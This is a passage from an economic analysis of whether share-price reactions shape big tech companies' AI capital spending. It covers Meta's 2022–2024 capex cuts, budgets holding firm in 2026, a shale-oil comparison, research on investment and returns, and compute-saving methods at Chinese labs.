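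Two days later, Meta (2022) forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023 and attributed nearly all of the growth to AI capacity. Free cash flow for the quarter was $173 million, down from $9.5 billion a year earlier. The shares fell 24% the next day and reached their lowest close, $88.91, on 3 November, according to Wagner (2023).

| Date | Capex for 2023 | Other news | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Oct 2022 | $34–39bn forecast | Revenue −4%, profit −52% | −24% |
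| 9 Nov 2022 | $34–37bn forecast | 11,000 jobs cut, 13% of staff | Rose modestly |
| 1 Feb 2023 | $30–33bn forecast | Data centre projects cancelled, $40bn more for buybacks | +23% |
| 26 Jul 2023 | $27–30bn forecast | Revenue growing again | +4% |
| 1 Feb 2024 | $28.1bn spent | First dividend, 2024 range raised to $30–37bn | +20% |

The November cut is the strongest sign that investors influenced Meta. It came two weeks after the October forecast, and Meta had published no new quarterly results in between. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (2022), Zuckerberg promised lower costs "than we outlined to investors recently". But SiliconANGLE (2022) shows that the capex forecast barely changed that day, with only the top of the range falling, by $2 billion. Most of the savings were in staff.

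Meta did much of what Altimeter had asked. In 2023 its headcount fell 22%, its capex fell by $3.9 billion, and its free cash flow reached $43 billion, a little above the $40 billion Altimeter had predicted. But Zuckerberg didn't cap spending on the metaverse. In February 2024 the company still expected losses at Reality Labs, its metaverse division, to increase meaningfully (Meta, 2024).

Meta also had good reasons to cut costs apart from its falling share price. Zuckerberg told staff that he had expected the pandemic surge in online business to last, and it hadn't. The company also blamed weak advertising demand and a strong dollar, according to CFO Dive (2022). CBS News' *Meta's value has plunged by $700 billion* (2022) adds Apple's new privacy rules, which Facebook expected to cost it $10 billion that year. Its list of the main reasons the shares fell doesn't mention data centres, so investors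 may not have been punishing AI spending in particular.

Other companies' budgets are inconclusive evidence of whether market reactions change spending. Amazon's shares halved in 2022, and it cut its capex by about a sixth in 2023. Alphabet's and Microsoft's shares fell less, and their capex rose, slightly at Alphabet and substantially at Microsoft. Amazon may have been responding to its share price, but it had also built too many warehouses for a pandemic boom that ended.

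Investors can explain at most part of Meta's cut. Meta spent $8.4 billion less in 2023 than the midpoint of its first forecast. About $3 billion of that came from the July revision, by which time Meta's shares had more than tripled from their low. Converge Digest's *Meta trims capex plans* (2023) attributes that revision to savings, particularly on non-AI servers, and to delays that pushed spending into 2024. The other $5 billion includes savings from a cheaper data centre design that Meta (2023) adopted in February.

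Investors rewarded Meta's cuts far more than the savings alone could justify. Patnaik (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg is living a stock market fairytale*, reports that Meta was gaining about $90 billion in market value on 2 February. That was ten times the $9 billion Meta had cut in total from the midpoints of its forecasts for capex and total expenses. Investors probably took the cuts as evidence of how Zuckerberg would run the company in future, but Sherwood News' *Meta shares soar despite the ad sag* (2023) also mentions a surprisingly good revenue forecast.

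The cuts didn't reduce Meta's AI ambitions for long. Reuters' *Meta stuns Street with lower costs, big buyback, upbeat sales* reported that Zuckerberg named efficiency and generative AI as the company's two big themes for 2023. A year later, Meta raised its 2024 capex range because it expected to need more AI capacity, but its shares jumped because quarterly revenue had grown 25%. When Meta raised the range again in April 2024, its shares fell by more than 10%. This time it didn't cut back, and it spent $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025.

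### Holding firm in 2026

When their shares fell in late 2025 and 2026, companies mostly reacted as Meta had in April 2024. The table shows what each company did with its budget.

| Company | Shares fell | Budget at the time | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | October 2025 | $70–72bn for 2025 | Set $115–135bn for 2026 |
| Oracle | December 2025 | $50bn for the year to May 2026 | Set $90–95bn for the following year |
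| Amazon | February 2026 | $200bn | Raised it to $220bn in July |
| Meta | April 2026 | $125–145bn | Raised the bottom to $130bn in July |
| Alphabet | July 2026 | $195–205bn | Kept the range in October |
| Meta | July 2026 | $130–145bn | Raised the bottom to $135bn in October |

None of the companies cut spending in response. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast twice, but it did so because of an accounting change and late deliveries. The day after the market fell at the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez still cited bank forecasts that AI-related capex would reach $1 trillion in 2027.

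Investors may still have had some effect, because the companies might have raised their budgets further if their shares had held up. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range twice after April but never the top. That is only weak evidence of restraint, since companies normally narrow their ranges as the year goes on.

A company that cares about its share price could also have reason not to cut AI spending. In the signalling model described earlier, investors see a big budget as a sign of strength, so they would see a cut as a sign of weakness. We therefore can't tell from the 2026 record whether managers were ignoring investors or were afraid of how investors would interpret a cut.

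The main difference from 2022 is probably revenue. When Meta cut its budget that year, its sales were falling and it could no longer be sure of filling the capacity it had planned, whereas in 2026 its sales were growing fast. Free cash flow doesn't explain the difference, because Meta's was about zero in the autumn of 2022 and negative in the autumn of 2026.

### Why pressure may fail

Some founders can't be outvoted. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, and Fortune's *You can't blame investors for being skeptical of Meta's enormous AI outlay* (2024) notes that the board can't fire him. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. But voting control doesn't explain the change since 2022 well, because Zuckerberg had it then too. Amazon and Microsoft also kept spending, though neither has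 a controlling shareholder. Control also doesn't protect a founder's wealth. Zuckerberg lost almost $88 billion in the year to October 2022.

Executives have also said they would rather spend too much than too little. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for spare infrastructure. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly.

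Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, is deciding whether to build $50 billion of data centres. If it builds and demand disappoints, it can recover $20 billion by using them for something else, so it loses $30 billion. If it doesn't build and demand is strong, it loses $90 billion of business to rivals. Building is the better choice whenever the chance of strong demand is above 25%, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.25 × 90 = 0.75 × 30). If investors lower their estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, Harrow's shares could fall a long way, but its managers would still be right to build even if they agreed with the investors.

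This argument depends on the $90 billion figure, which outsiders can't check. Managers who simply liked running a bigger company would say the same thing as Pichai and Zuckerberg, so the two executives' statements are weak evidence about their motives. The statements do suggest that only a very informative fall in the share price would change their minds.

Contracts make cuts slower and more expensive. Meta took a $1.34 billion charge for abandoned data centre assets at the end of 2022, when its cancellations were small by today's standards. The commitments and other obligations that Alphabet listed in July 2026 equal about four years of capex at its current rate. Investors who object now may therefore affect only budgets for 2028 or later, so it is too early to say they have failed.

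Cloud companies can also point to customers who are waiting for capacity. Alphabet and Amazon told investors in late 2025 that they were building to meet cloud demand, and Alphabet's backlog of signed contracts has grown a lot since. This demand is the best reason for a cloud company to ignore a falling share price, as long as its customers can pay. It applies much less to Meta, which used most of its data centres for its own products.

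### Two broader studies

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, late November 2026) mainly studies hiring, but it also tests for a link between market reactions and investment across many companies. It uses an index of AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that handles about 2% of the world's tokens. The index combines weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users. A company's AI beta measures how much its shares move with that index over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. A company can have a high AI beta even if its shares don't move with those of Nvidia or other AI companies. Health companies' shares, for example, tended to do about 0.5% worse in weeks when AI use grew one standard deviation faster than usual.

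Borri and colleagues measured each company's AI beta on 26 September 2025, then compared its capex in the next three financial quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. Among 1,323 companies, an AI beta one standard deviation higher was associated with about 9.6% more capex, after controlling for industry, size, recent share returns and other characteristics. For example, if a typical company's capex rose from $100 million to $105 million, a similar company with the higher beta would have increased its capex from $100 million to about $115 million. They found no significant link between AI beta and research and development spending once they added the controls.

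The result doesn't show that share prices cause spending. An AI beta measures how a share moves, not how highly investors value it, so a high beta isn't a reward. The simplest explanation is that some companies have more to gain from AI, which leads investors to bid up their shares when AI use grows and managers to invest more. Measuring beta before the spending rules out that the spending itself changed it, but many companies had already announced their plans by September 2025, so those plans may have affected it.

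A lower cost of capital is an unlikely explanation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a companion paper by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, finds that companies exposed to AI later earn higher returns, an "AI premium". If investors demand that premium as compensation for risk, these companies have a higher cost of capital, which should discourage them from investing.

Even as a correlation, the finding is weak evidence about hyperscalers, because they are only a handful of the 1,323 companies. Without controls, AI beta accounted for about 3% of the differences in capex growth.

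The second study is mostly about the hyperscalers. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) scores American public companies on how positively they talk about AI in quarterly earnings calls. The score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words in sentences about AI, divided by the length of the call. A company counts as AI-positive if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Almost 25% of companies qualified in the third quarter of 2025, up from near zero in 2016.

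Investment by AI-positive companies grew more slowly than that of other companies in 2023, but about 25 percentage points faster in the first three quarters of 2025. Since the start of 2024, AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in public companies' capex, while spending by the rest has shrunk slightly.

Most of that growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The largest 1% of companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points of growth from AI-positive companies in 2025. A single large company can account for all the growth in a group's spending. If one company increases its budget from $100 billion to $160 billion while 99 others keep theirs at $1 billion, their combined spending rises by 30%. Apple was also AI-positive in 2025, but it spent very little on data centres.

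The San Francisco Fed study measures managers' optimism and does not test share prices. The spending could cause the optimism, because a manager about to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres will speak well of AI when she defends the plan to investors. The study concludes that the largest companies seem to be responding to customer demand, but part of its evidence is what those companies told investors.

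A convincing test would need share prices to change for reasons unrelated to companies' prospects. The study of the 2003 mutual fund scandal, described earlier, comes close, and it suggests that share prices can change what managers spend on research. Nobody has found a similar event that affected the hyperscalers' AI budgets.

### Shale oil, where investors got their way

Shale companies get oil out of dense rock by fracturing it. A new well typically loses more than half of its output in the first year or so, so a company has to keep drilling to grow. In the early 2010s, investors valued these companies largely on how fast their output grew, and many boards tied executives' bonuses to that growth. American crude output rose from about 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 9.4 million in 2015. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the shale industry's free cash flow over the decade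 totaled minus $300 billion, and counted more than 190 bankruptcies.

Oil prices collapsed from late 2014, and by 2017 large shareholders were pressing the companies to return cash. Boards gradually tied pay less to output and more to free cash flow and returns on capital. But output kept rising, to about 12.3 million barrels a day in 2019, and companies became consistently cautious only after the pandemic crash of 2020.

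Oil producers were clearly being cautious by 2022. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel, about as much as in early 2014, but only about 600 rigs were drilling for it in the United States, compared with about 1,600 at the 2014 peak. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey that March, 59% of oil executives said investor pressure was the main reason listed producers were holding back. That pressure may not explain the whole gap, because each rig had become far more productive, equipment and workers were scarce, and executives may have found it convenient to blame shareholders. The most persuasive evidence that it mattered is that privately owned producers, which didn't have to please the stock market, expanded drilling faster.

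Shale companies had less to lose by holding back than AI companies do. Oil left in the ground can be sold later at the world price, and no shale producer could have won the whole market by drilling faster. A cloud company that doesn't build may lose its customers to a rival for years. Shale producers also had no older business to fund their wells, so they needed money from lenders and shareholders almost every year. This gave investors power over them that investors didn't have over the hyperscalers when the AI boom began.

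Executive pay also gives investors less influence over AI budgets than it gave them over shale drilling. Shale boards could change the bonus formula, but Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and his wealth is mostly in Meta shares. Amazon has paid its senior executives mainly in shares that they receive over time, without performance targets. Microsoft is closer to the shale model because it has tied part of its executives' share awards to measures such as cloud revenue. Its board could add free cash flow to the formula, so that building ahead of demand could lower executives' pay.

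Investors have gained influence over the hyperscalers since the companies began to need outside money, though Alphabet still earns far more from its older businesses than any shale producer did. Even in shale, where investors had much more power, lasting spending restraint came about three years after investors first organised to press for it.

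## Are the companies spending too much?

The hyperscalers have mostly kept spending when their shares fell. Whether they were right depends first on whether the investment will earn its cost of capital. The spending can be good or bad for society whether or not it earns that return.

### What one year's spending has to earn

The five largest spenders will put roughly $750 billion into capex in 2026. If the assets lose a fifth of their original value each year for five years and investors require a 10% return, the companies need $225 billion in the first year, of which $150 billion covers the lost value and $75 billion is the return. The return shrinks as the assets lose value, so the total falls to $210 billion in the second year and $165 billion in the fifth. The companies must earn these sums after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

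Spread evenly, the requirement is $198 billion a year, but that figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| How long the assets last | Investors require 10% | Investors require 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $302 billion a year | $328 billion a year |
| Five years | $198 billion a year | $224 billion a year |
| Servers six years, buildings 20 | $143 billion a year | $171 billion a year |

The last row uses Alphabet's split of 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centres. Asset life matters more than the cost of capital, and people disagree about it. Wu (2025), in *Surviving the AI Capex Boom*, writes that many analysts think two to three years is more realistic than the five to six that hyperscalers assume, because Nvidia releases better chips so quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors require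 a 15% return, which would put the first year's requirement at $300 billion. But an outdated chip still works and can keep earning money as long as computing capacity is scarce.

Each year's capex adds to the revenue the companies need. If they spent $750 billion every year on assets with five-year lives, by the fifth year they would need $975 billion a year after running costs. With running costs at 35% of revenue, that would take sales of $1.5 trillion a year. Wu cites a higher estimate from the consultancy Bain, that AI data centres will need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030.

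### Is the revenue arriving?

Amazon and Alphabet are the easiest companies to check because both report their cloud revenue. At the end of 2025, AWS was taking in revenue at a rate of $142 billion a year and Google Cloud at about $71 billion. If their growth rates from the third quarter of 2026 (39% and just over 100%) hold in the fourth, their combined annual rate will be about $127 billion higher at the end of 2026 than it was a year earlier.

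Data centres take time to build, so most of that growth probably came from capex in 2025 or earlier. The table assumes a one-year lag, assets that last five years, a 10% cost of capital and running costs of 35% of revenue.

| Amazon and Alphabet together, $ billions | Capex of 2025 | Capex of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | 223 | 420 |
| Needed in the first year, after running costs | 67 | 126 |
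| New cloud revenue needed | 103 | 194 |
| New cloud revenue | About 127 in 2026 | Not yet known |

On these assumptions the 2025 budgets are paying off, provided that older servers keep earning what they did before. The 2026 budgets need much more new revenue to pay off. Jassy's forecast of 40% growth would add about $79 billion to AWS's yearly sales in 2027, so Google Cloud would have to grow by about 80% to add the other $115 billion. It is growing faster than that now, but from a base half the size. The revenue requirement is somewhat overstated, because part of the capex is for Google's search engine or Amazon's deliveries, not for cloud services.

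By June, Alphabet and Oracle had reported unfilled orders totaling about $1.1 trillion, which suggests that the demand exists. But much of Oracle's total reportedly depends on OpenAI, which can pay only if its own customers spend far more than they do now or investors keep covering the difference.

In the autumn of 2026, customers were paying OpenAI about $50 billion a year and Anthropic about $67 billion. AI revenue has grown a lot since October 2025, when Wu put it at about $20 billion a year and concluded that it would have to grow a hundredfold to justify the expected data centres. Most of the gap remains, since the two labs' combined $117 billion would still have to grow about seventeenfold to reach Bain's $2 trillion. This comparison is rough, because the labs count sales through partners differently and other companies also sell AI.

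### Working backwards from the budgets

Wachter and Wachter approach the problem from the other end. They assume that the companies are investing sensibly and ask how productive AI would have to become for the spending to make sense. Their answer is that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7 times. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion, which Wachter and Wachter take to be just enough to replace equipment that was wearing out. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion worth.
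2. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will spend $2,452 billion. This includes an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, for which no company had issued guidance.
3. In the model, the amount of equipment that a company should own is proportional to its productivity. If productivity rises 2.7 times, the companies should own about $1,670 billion worth.
4. Getting there takes $155 billion of replacements in the first year, about $1,050 billion of new equipment, and $1,250 billion of replacements over the next three years. The total matches the $2,452 billion.

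In the model, the AI sector's output nearly doubles with its existing equipment and reaches 2.7 times its old level once the companies finish expanding. If productivity rose by less, some of the equipment would earn less than its cost of capital.

This calculation assumes that the companies aren't overspending, so it can't test whether they are. Its estimate of AI's productivity rises with spending, even when the money is wasted. If the companies had spent $3,500 billion in the same four years, the formula would give a productivity rise of 3.7 times. If $1,000 billion of the actual spending were wasted, the formula would still give 2.7 times, although the remaining spending would correspond to a rise of only 1.8 times.

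Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong. They cite collective over-optimism, as in the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s, and races in which each company invests as if it will win. If the productivity gains never come, they write, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They also repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. The required rise ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, which started from a small base. The calculation therefore implies a big improvement even without competition for the same customers, but it still assumes that each company's managers are right.

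The estimate also assumes that the cost of capital hasn't changed. In the model, a fall from 15% to 10% would by itself justify owning about 22% more equipment, which would reduce the required rise in productivity from 2.7 to 2.2 times. If investors have accepted lower returns for fear of being left behind, some of the spending that looks like confidence in AI is due to the lower cost of capital.

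The model is more useful as a forecast to check later. It implies that the AI sector's output will grow from about $870 billion a year to $2.3 trillion, adding about 5% to American GDP by 2030. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024, when he expected AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years. If the gain by 2030 is close to his forecast, the companies will have spent far too much. Wachter and Wachter note that the boom is visible in the investment data but not yet in the productivity data.

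However, a future cut in capex wouldn't prove that the companies had overspent. In the model's most cautious scenario, the 2.7-fold improvement is real but no further breakthrough follows. Yearly investment then settles at $441 billion, less than the companies are spending in 2026, because they have finished expanding and only need to replace what wears out.

### How heavy investors have fared

Past share returns offer evidence on overspending that doesn't assume managers are sensible. *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (Titman, Wei and Xie, 2004) found that American companies that sharply increased their capital investment later had lower share returns than comparable companies, by about 0.17% a month, or 2% a year. The gap was larger for companies with high cash flow and little debt, and significant only in periods when hostile takeovers were less common. Titman, Wei and Xie concluded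 that managers were expanding their companies for their own benefit and that investors were slow to notice.

Investment firms have since produced their own versions. Wu, who founded Sparkline Capital, ranked American shares by the companies' asset growth over the previous year and compared the top and bottom fifths. Quent Capital, an investment adviser, makes a similar comparison in *Soaring Capital Expenditures in the Tech Sector*, published by Advisor Perspectives, using a score that combines growth in assets (40%), in shares issued (40%) and in capex (20%).

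| Period | What the ranking uses | Yearly lead of cautious companies over heavy investors |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1996 | Capex compared with the previous three years | About 2% |
| 1963–2025 | Asset growth | 8.4% |
| 2006–2026 | Asset growth, share issues and capex growth | 2.65% |

The first row is from Titman and colleagues, the second from Wu and the third from Quent. (Quent's essay gives Titman and colleagues' gap as 16.8% a year, apparently a misreading of 0.168% a month.)

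Every quarter from December 1988 to June 2026, SEI, a fund manager, sorted American shares outside the financial sector into ten groups by how much the companies invested. Munoz (2026) reports in *Capex-Induced Sell-Off?* that the companies that invested most had weaker returns, whether SEI measured investment by asset growth, unusually high capex or money raised from outside. The companies that invested least didn't have the best returns either.

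Three of the four sources come from firms that sell investments. Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* notes that Wu's firm offers two funds based on his findings. These firms have a reason to choose the measure and period that produce the widest gap, but academic researchers found the same pattern long before the AI boom, and it has appeared in most of the countries they have studied. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Wu's 8.4% counts every company equally, so it mostly reflects small companies, and it excludes trading costs. Quent's smaller gap in the most recent twenty years could mean investors have learned from the earlier research, or that Quent measures something different.

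AI companies fit the pattern in several ways:

- Their budgets have grown extremely fast. Oracle's capex had risen 249% in a year when Wu wrote in October 2025, the most among the 100 largest American companies.
- They began the boom with high cash flow and little debt, and most are too large for a hostile takeover. Those are the conditions in which Titman and colleagues found the largest gap.
- Their business has changed. The capex of the Magnificent Seven rose from 4% to 15% of revenue between 2012 and 2025. Analysts expected Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet each to spend between 21% and 35% of revenue over the following year, more than AT&T did at the height of the telecoms boom.
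- They are now raising money from outside, which is one of SEI's three warning signs.

But the pattern would have been a poor guide to these same companies for a decade. The Magnificent Seven returned 27.5% a year from the end of 2014 to September 2025, while their capex was rising. An investor who avoided companies with fast-growing assets would have missed much of that return. The averages come from thousands of companies, and a few exceptionally profitable ones can differ from them for a long time.

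Low later returns are also weak evidence of overspending. They may only reflect a lower cost of capital, as some of the research on other countries suggests. Shares can do badly because they were already too expensive. Wu looked at American internet companies whose shares cost more than 25 times sales at the start of 2000. Their sales grew 12% a year over the next two decades, but their shares fell by about 80% in two years and took 18 years to recover.

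### Railways, fibre and data centres

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent more than $500 billion laying fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that arrived later than they expected. According to Wu, they laid 80 million miles of fibre, 85% of which was unused after the crash. The price of bandwidth fell 90%, an index of telecoms shares fell 92%, and 25 years later the index was still 60% below its peak. The cheap bandwidth helped companies such as Netflix and Facebook grow.

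The AI boom resembles the telecoms boom in scale and circular financing, but most of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom lay unused, while cloud companies in 2026 have so far had customers waiting for capacity. That is a good reason to doubt that the existing data centres are a mistake. It is weaker evidence about those under construction, because some of the waiting customers are labs spending investors' money.

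Economists disagree about whether the AI boom is larger than earlier ones, mainly because they count different things. Aldasoro and colleagues counted American spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other computing equipment, which came to about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. That was similar to the shale boom and half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were over five times as large relative to GDP.

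That comparison is now out of date. Aldasoro and colleagues cited forecasts that yearly spending on American data centres would rise by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years. The five largest spenders have raised their worldwide capex by about $360 billion in 2026 alone. Data centres made up about half of the 1% of GDP. If American spending on them has also doubled, the total is now about 1.5%, still below the dot-com rise. Wachter and Wachter's 2.4% is higher partly because it includes spending abroad.

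Wu adjusts for how long the assets last. Railways last about 30 years and AI chips about five, so keeping a dollar's worth of chips for as long as a railway means buying it six times. On that basis the AI boom is larger than the railway boom that followed the American Civil War. The adjustment accounts for the spending companies need to maintain their capacity, but the chips' short lives also mean that a glut would clear faster, because surplus chips lose most of their value within a few years, whereas unused fibre can depress prices for decades.

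For the same reason, an AI bust would probably leave society with less of lasting use than earlier busts did. Americans went on using railways and fibre long after their builders had gone bankrupt. American railways grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, although panics in 1873 and 1893 ruined hundreds of companies. Railways abandoned about 63% of that track, but only decades later, when cars and motorways took their traffic. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, partly because of the railways. After an AI bust, the buildings and power connections would remain useful, but they account for only about a quarter to a third of a data centre's cost.

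Economic growth usually slows for a while after an investment boom ends. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth a year after earlier booms was, on average, more than one percentage point lower than its average during the boom. The slowdown was worst after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small. They found little sign that growth was permanently higher five years later, even after booms driven by new technology.

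### What fund managers think

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. In its latest survey, from 6 to 12 November 2026, a record net 38% said companies were overinvesting, according to *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026). "Net" means the percentage who say companies invest too much minus the percentage who say too little. If 50% said too much and 12% said too little, the result would be 38%, so the net figure doesn't show how many managers think companies are overspending.

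Managers answered other questions in a similar mood:

- 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months.
- Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).
- 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, up from 23% in October, as Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports. It was the most common answer for the first time since the summer.
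- 38% thought hyperscalers' bonds were the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of private credit at 30%.

The 169 managers in the survey oversee $461 billion, and they had recently lost money on AI. An index of chipmakers had fallen 27% since early October, according to Bloomberg's report in Al Bayan. People tend to criticize a company's spending more after its shares fall, so the record partly reflects recent prices. The overinvestment question also covers companies in general, although managers were clearly thinking about AI spending.

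Michael Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist who runs the survey, took the answers as a call to pause AI spending, but the managers' own portfolios show less alarm. In October, the percentage of managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark was 37 percentage points higher than the percentage holding less. By November the gap had shrunk to 12 points, the largest monthly fall since June 2006, but managers holding more still outnumbered those holding less. Managers who thought the companies were ruining themselves would presumably have sold more.

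### Could society need more spending?

Caixin Global argued in July 2026 that AI companies might be spending too much for their shareholders and still too little for everyone else. Internet platforms grew at almost no extra cost and kept users because those users' friends were there too. AI models cost money every time someone uses them, need constant investment, and have no comparable hold on users. So most of the benefit goes to others, and private companies invest less than society would want. In this view, high American share prices help to correct the shortfall by making losses easy to fund.

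Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, could build a data centre for $60 billion that would earn $50 billion in today's money and provide $25 billion in benefits to other people. Society would gain $15 billion, but investors who judged the plan correctly would reject it. If they were 20% too optimistic, they would value its earnings at $60 billion, and the project could go ahead.

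In a bubble, though, investors also fund projects that aren't worth building. Harrow's next data centre might cost the same $60 billion but earn only $35 billion and bring others $10 billion. Society would lose $15 billion, but investors who overestimated its earnings by 75% would still pay for it. The argument therefore supports mild over-optimism at most, and nobody knows how large the outside benefits are.

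This argument is also weaker for data centres than it seems. Suppose a law firm saves $1,000 on a task that costs it $10 of computing. The cloud company can't collect the other $990, but that doesn't mean it has built too few servers. Firms with such valuable tasks are already buying computing, so unless a shortage is keeping some of them out, the next server will mostly handle tasks worth about $10. Companies underinvest mainly in things that others can use without paying, such as research that rivals copy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on computing to develop new models as on running models for customers, so the argument fits a lab's budget better than a cloud company's.

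Duplicated work, by contrast, pushes companies toward spending too much, as in the earlier example of five companies racing for one prize. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 model by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that reaches the same conclusion for research spending. Not all of the duplication is waste, because it gives customers lower prices and some choice of supplier.

The two sides make opposite assumptions about whether a company can keep the benefits of AI for itself. Caixin Global assumes that none can, which would give companies too little reason to invest. Wu describes executives who think that whoever wins in AI could win search, shopping and social media as well, and a race for that prize would lead companies to invest too much. Customers have moved readily between models, which supports Caixin Global's assumption. But companies set their budgets according to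 what they believe, so they may be investing too much even if Caixin Global is right.

Spending can also endanger people who have no say in it. The owners of a data centre bear only part of the cost if a crash spreads through lenders to the rest of the economy, or if someone uses a more powerful model to do serious harm. Suppose Harrow's first data centre raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 500. The expected cost would be $20 billion, more than the $15 billion that society stood to gain. Such probabilities are guesses, but even a very small probability can turn society's expected gain into a loss.

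For China, which has no comparable bubble, Caixin Global recommends state-backed finance and bank credit, and accepts some waste to avoid falling behind. Governments can fund research with wide benefits and keep funding it when share prices fall, though officials may also choose badly. However, Caixin Global describes China and the United States as about even in AI even though China spends far less, which weakens the case that China urgently needs to spend more. The benefits of research can also cross borders. Companies elsewhere can use the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot give away, and Chinese companies can learn from American research that they didn't pay for.

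## Does rewarding spending change what kind of AI gets built?

A lab can spend the right amount on AI and still spend it on the wrong things. Critics of the boom argue that when investors make compute easy to fund, labs build larger models and neglect cheaper methods, other lines of research and safety work. This is true only if labs do less of that work than they would if investors were less generous. A shrinking share of the budget doesn't prove it. If a lab's budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while the share spent on safety falls from 10% to 5%, its safety spending still rises from $100 million to $500 million. That could still be neglect if its models have become much more dangerous.

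### Larger models or cheaper methods?

Cheaper compute reduces what a lab gains by saving each unit, but efficiency research can still become more valuable if the lab uses enough additional compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 units at $10 million each, and a new method would cut its needs by 20%. The method is worth $200 million. If investors' enthusiasm then lowers the cost to $8 million a unit and the lab expands to 110 units, its bill falls to $880 million and the method is worth only $176 million. If it expands to 150 units instead, its bill rises to $1.2 billion and the method is worth $240 million. Frontier labs' compute bills have grown many times over, so readily available capital has probably made efficiency research more valuable to them.

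Efficiency improved quickly while budgets grew. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses estimates that better algorithms made a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year, while spending on the largest models grew about 3.6-fold a year. It also uses a cautious estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality fell ninefold a year. These figures don't show which labs made the improvements, or whether they would have made more with less money.

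Grogan makes the strongest version of the opposite case. He argues that high training costs served a financial purpose as well as a technical one. They made the labs look hard to compete with, which justified higher valuations, and they returned the investors' money to the cloud companies as revenue. If that were the main reason for large training runs, companies outside such deals should have trained more cheaply. But Meta used its own cash to train Llama 3.1-405B, and the estimated cost of the training compute was more than twice that of GPT-4.

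### How Chinese labs save compute

Chinese labs are the usual evidence that tight budgets lead to cheaper methods. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes three techniques they have relied on:

- **Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, or 5.5%, according to Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*. It therefore does roughly as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. It needs much more memory than that model, because all 671 billion must stay loaded in case the router picks them.
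- **Sparse attention.** A language model normally compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons. If the model compares each token with only 2,000 earlier ones that look relevant, it needs about 200 million.
- **Quantization.** Engineers store each parameter less precisely. At 16 bits each, 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up about 335, though the model may lose some accuracy. Moonshot applied this during training, so that the model learned to work with the coarser numbers.

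None of these ideas is exclusive to China. Google researchers were training large mixture-of-experts language models by 2021, and Zhao notes that the technique isn't unique to Chinese labs. But Chinese labs have depended more on such savings.

Chinese AI developers also had much less private investment. Lee (2026), in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 times as much in the United States. Yet in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Zhao put the gap at about seven months.

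The 23-fold gap in private investment exaggerates how much Chinese labs achieved with less. It leaves out what large companies spend from their own cash, and Capital Group estimates that American technology companies' capex in 2026 will be 6.7 times that of their Chinese counterparts. Chinese AI engineers also earn far less than American ones, about $57,000 a year (Ngai and Leung, 2026, *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*). And Chinese labs may have gained from American spending through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because the labs have also published real innovations.

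### Investors, chips or customers?

Chinese labs had at least three reasons to economise, and only one of them has to do with investors.

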